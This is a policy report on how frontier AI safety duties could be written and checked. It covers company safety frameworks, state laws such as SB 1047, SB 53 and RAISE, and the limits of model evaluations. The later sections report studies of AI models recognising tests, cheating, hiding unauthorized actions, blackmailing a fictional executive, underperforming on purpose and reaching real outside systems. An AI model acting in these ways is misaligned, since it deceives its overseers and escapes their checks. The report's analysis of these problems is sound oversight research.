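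Some of the high scores mean little. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for keeping their promise to label AI-generated images and audio, but only eight made models that produce either. At least six companies therefore got full marks because they had nothing to label.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the AI risk management organization SaferAI, scores the text of 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a loose one ("we may consider").

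The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. G42 came third with 24%, and SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework. The scores are low partly because SaferAI set a demanding standard, comparing a young industry with some that have had decades of practice.

Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | Kept its 2023 commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Quality of its framework (SaferAI) |
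|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two rankings are similar, but the scores are far apart. OpenAI could truthfully advertise 83% and a critic could truthfully cite 33%.

SaferAI's scores measure what a company has promised in its framework, and Wang and colleagues' scores measure what it has published about its conduct. Neither study could examine internal practice, so a careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful one that publishes little. SaferAI also scored whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, so the hypothetical Company A would get credit for a clear threshold, however high.

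Telling a careful developer from a careless one requires access to the company. Evaluators placed inside companies may get that access, and the evaluation group METR saw some unpublished material when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

### What goes wrong without a fixed measure

A developer that writes its own test can change it after seeing the result. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. xAI published the final framework in August without those thresholds. It may have had other reasons for removing them, and the draft did not commit it to keeping them. But xAI could not have removed the thresholds if they had been in a regulation.

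SaferAI found that other companies had also weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. California's 30-day rule on publishing and justifying changes now limits this a little, but it apparently covers only the frameworks that companies wrote for the law, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and not their voluntary policies. SaferAI scored Anthropic on its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive than the company's legal framework. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, so its score of 34% does not apply to the current policy.

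Companies also become hard to compare. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another project that grades AI companies, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI attributes the difference to its narrow focus on written commitments. Meta's framework describes specific threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Other graders also count published research and safety reports. Both ways of grading are reasonable, but a customer or legislator can't learn from either which company is safer.

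The frameworks don't cover the same dangers. Google DeepMind's covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI systems that do AI research. Cohere's leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of models acting autonomously, because it considers research on these risks still immature. Cohere therefore has no threshold for autonomy to compare with Google DeepMind's.

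Finally, an outside critic can call a practice weak but usually not unlawful. In 2023 the companies promised to protect the weights of their unreleased models. For 11 of the 16, Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of any of the three practices they looked for. The average score across all 16 was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.) Some of the 11 may have had good security that they sensibly kept quiet about, and some barely develop models at all. The commitments gave no official the job of checking whether companies kept them, and no one faced a penalty.

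In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. Critics could only complain. Under SB 53, a large developer that released a new frontier model today without summarizing its risk assessments could face a civil penalty. General consumer law sometimes applies to broken promises too, as California's suit against OpenAI may show, but the state has to prove that the company misled people.

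### The case for voluntary rules

*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, a position the vice president defended on the day of the accord. Voluntary rules have some advantages. Governments can agree on them quickly, companies can try different methods, and legislators can see what works before they write it into law.

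There is good evidence that oversight can start faster without a law. Under the accord, the six companies are supposed to have auditors in place about three months after signing, while the Illinois audit requirement takes effect about a year and a half after the law passed. CAISI also did its first 40 or so assessments without waiting for Congress to act. As of early December, though, the accord's first deadlines have not passed, and hiring an auditor is much easier than finishing an audit.

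The evidence that companies learn from each other is weaker. SaferAI calculated that a company adopting the best practice in any of the 12 frameworks for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies haven't been copying each other's good practices. The gap is widest in governance, where the best practices together would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Technical difficulty can't explain much of that gap. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

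The accord's second and third layers address this weakness. If all six companies set up internal and outside audits, the accord will have spread a practice that most frameworks lacked.

Industry groups may also help. In Wang and colleagues' study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. But the Forum's members are also among the largest developers, and the researchers suspect that the earliest signatories did better because the commitments already matched how they worked. Without a record of what each company did before it signed, the scores can't show that the commitments changed anything.

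There is some precedent for agreeing on good practice before making it law, since California's framework requirement grew out of voluntary frameworks. The accord's signatories also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But the companies that signed commitments in 2023 meant them to last until regulation covered the same issues, and more than three years later Congress has passed no such law.

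Vagueness and secrecy cause much of the trouble, rather than the lack of legal force. Many ISO standards are also voluntary, but they are precise enough for an outsider to check compliance. After scoring the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future ones state what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and suggested that companies report publicly on their progress, perhaps after six months. The accord neither specifies such evidence nor calls for public progress reports. The six companies could still publish the minimum standards they adopt in January and their auditors' findings, and outsiders could then compare them without any new law.

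## Ways of writing a safety duty so that compliance can be checked

Lawmakers have four main ways to write a safety duty. A prescriptive duty names a step that the company must take. A performance-based duty sets a required result and lets the company choose the method. A management-based duty requires the company to plan for a risk and then run a process to control it. A general standard of conduct, such as "take reasonable care", leaves a court to decide later whether the company did enough.

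Suppose a state wants to stop AI models from helping novices make a dangerous virus. A prescriptive law would require every developer to install a specific filter. A performance-based law would limit how many volunteers in a trial could produce a workable plan with the model's help. Under a management-based law, each developer would assess the risk, write down its safeguards and follow them. Under a reasonable care standard, each developer would do what it thought sensible, and a court might review that decision after an attack.

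| Form of duty | Who must know what | When a breach shows | Where the state AI laws use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The regulator must know in advance which step works | As soon as someone checks whether the company took the step | Reporting deadlines and the basic facts in a transparency report |
| Performance-based | The regulator must know how much harm to allow and how to measure it | When someone runs the test | Nowhere |
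| Management-based | The company must know its own risks, and the regulator must know enough to judge the plan | When someone compares the plan with the company's records and conduct | The frontier AI framework |
| General standard of conduct | A court must be able to work out what a careful company would have done | Usually after harm and a lawsuit | The exemption for false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith |

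### Prescribed steps in meat plants

US law has long required federal inspectors to be present in meat plants and to check carcasses by sight and smell. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how this "poke and sniff" method proved inadequate. Meat that looks and smells fresh can carry dangerous bacteria, so an inspector could carry out every prescribed check and still pass meat that made people ill.

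A company can also take a required step in a way that achieves nothing. US rules on chemical accidents require refresher training for workers at least every three years. An inspector can easily check the dates, but a plant could meet the deadline by showing a video that workers ignore.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) weighs these problems against the advantages of specific rules, which give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce. One of its examples is a rule that developers must fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method based on people's ratings of a model's answers. That rule would have tied companies to one method while they were still inventing others.

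Coglianese and Lazer argue that prescriptive rules work best when companies operate in similar ways and their technology is stable. Frontier developers are few and work in fairly similar ways, but their technology changes within months.

### The one-in-a-billion target for aircraft

US aviation rules require any failure that would be catastrophic for an airliner to be "extremely improbable". *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), turns this into a numerical target of about one in a billion per flight hour. Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often.

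The figure comes from a kind of budget for accidents. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, which discusses a draft of the guidance, explains that a given system failure should have less than a 1-in-100 chance of causing a catastrophic accident in 10 million flight hours. If the average flight lasts T hours, those 10 million hours contain 10^7/T flights. If P is the probability of such an accident on one flight, then:

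(10^7 / T) × P < 10^-2, so P / T < 10^-9 per flight hour

If an aircraft had 100 possible failures of this kind, each right at the limit, together they would cause about one catastrophic accident every 10 million hours.

Nobody can test for this directly, because a billion hours is more than 110,000 years. Instead, engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual parts. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in 10 billion. The calculation alone does not decide whether an aircraft complies. Under an early version of the guidance, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1*, the agency's pilots and engineers made that decision using their technical judgment, and the calculations only supplemented it.

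Whether the one-in-a-billion target applies to a malfunction can depend on the manufacturer's assumptions. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct a malfunction of MCAS, the automatic flight-control software on its 737 MAX, so it rated the malfunction as less than catastrophic and the target did not apply. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

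### What makes a number workable

The aviation target uses a familiar unit, the flight hour, which airlines already count. AI has no agreed equivalent, and the state AI laws don't supply one. The choice of unit would matter a great deal. If the target allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per conversation, a model that had a billion conversations a week would be expected to cause about one catastrophe a week.

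The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* traces aviation's numerical criteria to historical data on accidents and hazardous incidents. AI has no record of catastrophes on the scale that the state laws describe, so legislators have little to base a number on.

Nuclear regulators had a similar problem. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt accidental death that people living near a plant already face. Because estimates of such rare events are uncertain, the commission uses the goal to guide its rules and does not require each plant to prove that it meets the goal.

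A test must also resemble real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars, rigged to detect emissions tests, emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The EU began requiring on-road tests for new types of car in 2017. Some AI models can also tell when they are being tested.

Finally, someone must be able to revise the rules as experience accumulates. With *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA changed its criteria for assessing aircraft systems, partly because of accidents and incidents in service and partly because of new technology. The words "extremely improbable" are in the binding regulation, while the number that defines them is in guidance, which is easier to change. Coglianese and Lazer describe other regulators that put general terms in the rule and the detail in nonbinding guidance. A legislature could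 do the same for AI by prohibiting unreasonable risk in the statute and asking an agency to work out the numbers over time.

### Safety plans in food and chemical plants

Limits on bacteria in meat are hard to enforce by testing alone, because laboratories can test only so many samples and some meat has to leave the plant before the results arrive. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which sets limits on E. coli and Salmonella, therefore also required meat and poultry plants to use a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points.

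A plant using this system maps each stage of production and looks for points where it can control contamination, such as a cooking step. The plant itself sets a limit for each point, perhaps a minimum temperature, decides how to monitor it, and keeps the records. If the plant misses a limit, it must find the cause, prevent a recurrence and keep the affected food off the market.

A frontier AI framework works much the same way, but with capability thresholds instead of temperatures. Coglianese and Lazer argue that a management-based duty suits problems where harm is hard to measure and where companies or their technology vary too much for a single prescribed method. Frontier AI fits that description well.

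But the food and chemical rules also came with inspectors. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, USDA inspectors were in meat plants continuously. They could read a plant's plan and all related records, and take their own samples. The EPA could inspect a chemical plant without warning to see whether it was following its plan. Canada required fish processors to get their plans approved in advance, but the US did not, and its Food and Drug Administration visited US processors only once a year.

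Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to show why inspection matters. Planning costs a company C. Carrying out the plan then brings it a net payoff M, which can be negative. A company will plan voluntarily if the payoff it expects exceeds C, and will carry out the plan voluntarily if M turns out to be positive. Otherwise the government needs one penalty for failing to plan and another for failing to carry out the plan.

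In the model, deterrence depends on the expected penalty, so a $1 million fine with a one-in-ten chance of detection counts as $100,000. Suppose a developer has promised to let an outside laboratory test its safeguards before release, and the tests would cause a two-week delay that costs it $20 million. A maximum fine of $1 million would not make it wait even if the state were certain to catch it, though bad publicity might.

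A company that must analyze its own risks and write a safety plan can game the duty by doing as little analysis as possible, hiding what it finds, or choosing the cheapest plan instead of the safest. This design also helps explain why the state AI laws reward vague promises, since a company with an ambitious plan takes on more legal risk once the government can enforce it.

Massachusetts took a less strict approach in its Toxics Use Reduction Act. Plants that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must plan how to use less, but they don't have to follow the plan or show it to the public. In a 1997 survey, about 80% of plants reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, although the plants were reporting on themselves. The result also may not carry over to AI developers, because using fewer chemicals can save money and delaying a profitable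 model usually does not.

Coglianese and Nash reached a less favorable conclusion in a broader assessment, *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. They found that such strategies can help, but are unlikely to produce results large or reliable enough to make them the main means of environmental protection.

### Reasonable care on two tugboats

In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York ran into a gale off New Jersey, and two barges sank. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed weather reports that had led other tugs to take shelter. No statute required a receiver, and most tug companies did not supply them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

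The standard adapted to a new technology without new legislation, and the owner could not escape liability just because its competitors were equally careless. But the owner learned what the law had required only four years after the barges sank. Companies facing such a standard can also prepare for a lawsuit instead of an accident, by compiling impressive records of their deliberations and hiring sympathetic experts.

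### SB 1047 and reasonable care

California came close to applying this standard to frontier AI. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have banned the release of a model that posed such a risk.

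SB 1047 would have made compliance easier to check than the laws that followed it. A developer's safety protocol would have had to be objective and detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. Developers would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them and, from 2026, have a compliance audit every year.

A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with protocols for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer with a poor protocol could not have shown reasonable care just by proving that its competitors' protocols were equally poor.

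Earlier, stricter drafts of the bill required "reasonable assurance" of safety and created a Frontier Model Division. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described one of the division's tasks as issuing standards "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks". Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, removed the assurance requirement and the division in August 2024.

According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the sponsors accepted the change to reasonable care because models can behave unexpectedly and courts already know that standard well. Critics had also worried about the cost of a new institution, so the amendments had an existing state agency issue guidance, which developers had to consider but did not have to follow. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* judged that the change to reasonable care probably meant less rigor in safety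 but more legal certainty.

AI companies and investors had pressed for changes. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, argued that the bill would hinder innovation and create arbitrary obstacles for the industry. In a letter that July, Anthropic (2024) objected to the state judging a company's precautions before any harm had occurred. It argued that developing best practices still required original research and that the state could be wrong about what worked. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.

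Anthropic proposed that developers choose the content of their own safety protocols and publish them. Before a catastrophe, the state would mainly punish dishonesty and failures to publish or follow a protocol. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if a poor protocol had materially contributed to it. This would give companies a strong reason to be careful, but a catastrophe could cost more than a company is worth, and liability beyond that amount would add no deterrence.

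The August amendments partly addressed this objection by allowing fines only for safety violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The attorney general could still seek an injunction before that point. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) called this power much narrower than before but still open to overreach.

Governor Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. His message focused on which models the bill covered, not on reasonable care. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

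SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same compute threshold and does no more to address small, dangerous models. The larger change was to the duty, which is close to what Anthropic had proposed in 2024. But SB 53 lacks the special rule on liability after a catastrophe that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, so victims would have to rely on other law.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 the year before. That description fits some of SB 1047, such as the requirement that a developer be able to shut a model down completely, but not its central duty of reasonable care.

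### The ban in the original RAISE bill

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE bill, again used an outcome standard. It banned a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but it did not define "unreasonable". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

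| | SB 1047 as passed | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guidance for the court | Four factors for judging reasonable care | None | None needed, since the ban is gone |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine for a safety violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
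| Fine possible before harm | Only if the risk is imminent | Yes | Yes |

Supporters presented the ban as ordinary product safety. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, compared it to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars. Parents, in a letter to Governor Kathy Hochul published by Tech Oversight (2025), called it "a basic duty of care as would apply in any other industry". The parents' comparison is better because seatbelt rules specify what manufacturers must install, while the RAISE bill left developers to work out what would make a model safe enough.

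The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that the bill would give the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. A court would have made the final decision, but developers would still have had to guess which risks the attorney general, and then a judge, would consider unreasonable.

When signing the bill, Hochul similarly complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). She had opened negotiations by proposing a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and the requirement for more detailed frameworks, but lost the ban.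 Based on the original bill's timetable, the ban seems to have been in force for about a week in March 2026 before the amendment repealed it.

In its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), the industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment with California because it gave companies clearer expectations. The final text is clearer about documents, but when the safety standard was criticized as vague, the negotiators removed it. They could instead have added factors like those in SB 1047, or told the new state office to define unreasonable risk by regulation.

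### Management-based duties without inspectors

The best argument for management-based duties is that AI safety is a young field. Schuett and colleagues accept much of this argument and recommend starting with general principles, because the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve those practices. They expect the rules to become more specific over time.

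They also recommend that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply the principles, and that governments urgently build their own expertise. They assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The state laws give developers the flexibility without much of this oversight. They also omit the basic principle, since none requires a frontier model to be safe.

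Coglianese and Lazer think that, most often, a company gains too little from planning or from following its plan to do either properly on its own. The regulator then has to see the company's data, judge whether the plan fits the data, and check that the company carries out the plan. The Illinois compliance audit will mainly cover this last step, and SB 53 gives California's officials no specific power to inspect a model. New York's new office could use its rulemaking power to ask for more.

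Because the field is young, it makes sense to let developers write their own plans. But nobody yet knows which plans work, so there is also reason to check them more carefully. The USDA combined plans written by meat and poultry plants with inspectors and a few fixed limits on bacteria. States could similarly keep developers' frameworks, add inspection, and set fixed limits only where a reliable test exists.

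Lawmakers could also revive SB 1047's requirement for a protocol that a third party can check. In 2024 Anthropic wanted lower expectations for precise, reproducible tests because safety policies were still "wet clay". That was a reasonable concern when its policy was less than a year old. The policy is now more than three years old, and a requirement to write it clearly would not stop Anthropic from revising it.

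## What evaluations of AI models can and cannot prove

A test can show that an AI model is able to do something dangerous. It is much harder to show that a model can't do it, or that it won't while millions of people use it. A legal limit on risk would need tests that could show this, and they mostly don't exist. A legislature could already require developers to run certain tests and record them properly, but it could not yet set a sensible pass mark for the overall risk of a catastrophe.

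### From a named harm to an estimate of risk

It takes seven steps to get from a harm to an estimate of risk, and an assessor has to make a judgment at each one. Take the hypothetical virus-planning trial with 100 volunteers:

1. Name the harm. The state laws give its scale, but the assessor must still pick a scenario, such as a lone novice making a known virus or a trained team improving one.
2. Choose a capability that would enable the harm. This depends on what stops people now. If the obstacle is skill at the laboratory bench, a test of written plans measures the wrong thing.
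3. Build a test. The assessor must judge whether the volunteers resemble real attackers, and whether a plan that experts mark as workable would actually work.
4. Draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the volunteers had too little time, poor tools or no practice with it.
5. Set a threshold. Someone must decide how many workable plans are too many.
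6. Test the safeguards. The assessor must judge whether the people who attacked the filter were as skilled and patient as real attackers would be.
7. Infer the risk in real use. This means estimating how many people would try, how many could get the materials, and how many would have succeeded without the model.

The last step involves the most guesswork. Two assessors could accept the same test result but differ by a factor of ten on each of the three quantities in this step, so their risk estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand.

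A test can easily overstate what a model can do. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study of code that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. The code passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of it.

Poor elicitation has the opposite effect, and a model might also underperform on purpose. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release, it used AI to search the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concluded that this was unlikely, although the search caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading, which an outsider could not have judged as confidently from the scores alone.

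Chance variation can also make it unclear whether a result exceeds a threshold. If the limit is 20 workable plans out of 100 and the volunteers produce 22, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 31%. Only a larger trial could settle whether the company is over the limit.

A laboratory can measure how many dangerous requests its automated filters catch without learning whether the filters are running everywhere they should. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters, which are called classifiers. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to a blog post on the disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

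### What a record without failures proves

Even a well-designed test needs a surprising number of trials to show that failures are rare. Let p be the chance that a model fails on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

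To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a developer needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of trials needed is 3 divided by the failure rate (3 / 0.0001). If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week at that rate, with a million requests |
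|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Showing that a model is dangerous takes far fewer trials than showing that it is safe. In a 2026 study of misbehavior by AI agents in simulated workplaces, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorized action in 19 of 20 runs of one research task and hid 11 of those actions, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). Twenty runs are enough to show that the model can behave this way, but 20 runs without a failure would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The researchers warned that 20 runs per model, in scenarios chosen to find failures, could not support a general safety ranking.

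The rule of three also depends on conditions that AI tests often break. The developer must fix the number of trials in advance and report all of them, because a developer that reruns a test until it gets a clean record has shown very little. The trials must also be independent. If a model's failures depend mostly on the scenario, then 30,000 runs of the same 100 scenarios count as closer to 100 independent trials than to 30,000.

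The 3/n bound also holds only if every failure is detected. If a detector catches only a share d of failures, the bound rises to 3/(dn), so missing half of them doubles it. This correction works only if the misses are random. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had got into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a whole set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

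Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. This is much stronger evidence, but it still depends on the detector. Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so it would not have seen an incident that the first scan missed.

The bound applies only to trials drawn at random, and an attacker chooses prompts deliberately. A model that gives dangerous help in response to one prompt in 10 million would pass 30,000 random trials 99.7% of the time. If an attacker found that prompt and posted it online, everyone who used it would get the dangerous help. Developers therefore pay people to search for such prompts, but a failed search shows only that those people did not find one in the time they had.

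### Models that recognize a test

The bound also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in real use, but models can increasingly tell tests from real use. In a November 2026 study, METR describes how researchers used AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

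*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings during a safety test and in similar situations in anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of the usual fear, that a model will behave well only while someone is watching. The models' reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases and in 5% to 24% of the real ones.

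Success seemed to depend on what the model thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their data, perhaps because they treated a genuine warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference, while telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample.

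A week later, another experiment suggested the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that it could complete by cheating, but in only 7% when an added line stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

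These results show that a legislature cannot correct test scores by adding the same safety margin to each one. Models can behave better or worse in tests than they do outside them, and the size of the difference depends on the model and on what it infers the test is about.

Developers report how often their models recognize tests, but not always how this changes the models' behavior. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to review its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount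 the audit results.

The tester's identity can also affect the results. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Some older models mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognized the person. Newer models don't, so an auditor who reads their reasoning would miss that recognition.

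Tests lose value when models already know them. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs of one scenario. Several later Claude models scored zero on the same evaluation, but according to Exame, Anthropic cautioned that prior knowledge of the test could have influenced the results.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore still help to rank models, but a pass mark requires an accurate failure rate, which the test did not give for any of them.

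### Abilities that outgrow the tests

A company that can't rule out bad behavior can still argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

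The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.

Developers can argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious harm only while someone can measure how weak it is. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is getting harder. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers,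 and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months.

Evaluators can run out of tasks that are hard enough to challenge a model. In January, METR (2026) already noted that the latest models failed relatively few of its tasks. Once a model completes nearly every task, the test can show only that its ability is above a certain level. Creating harder tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 27 hours would require 2,700 hours, well over a year's work for one person.

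The other difficulty is that much important work has no answer key, so METR added tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are informative, but they depend on the markers' opinions, and other experts might disagree.

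The choice of task also greatly affects the result. In June, METR (2026) reported that agents could recreate complex computer programs that would take a person weeks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that by October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In that work, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing certain kinds of code. A law that set a limit in hours would have to specify the tasks in great detail.

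It would have to specify the analysis too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's calculations to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could shift an individual model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 27 hours would then have a true value of about 12 or 62 hours.

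There has been a dispute over whether Anthropic's July models crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for models that could automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR could not say for certain, even though it had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and a lot of other unpublished data.

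### What a law could require now

A checker could verify several useful requirements from records or by repeating some of the work, even if people disagree about how dangerous the model is.

| Requirement | Ready to write into law? | What a checker would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Run stated kinds of tests before release and at set intervals | Yes | Dates and test records |
| Document the model version, tools, time limits, number of trials and active safeguards | Yes | The written method |
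| Keep enough detail for someone else to repeat the test | Yes | A rerun of a sample |
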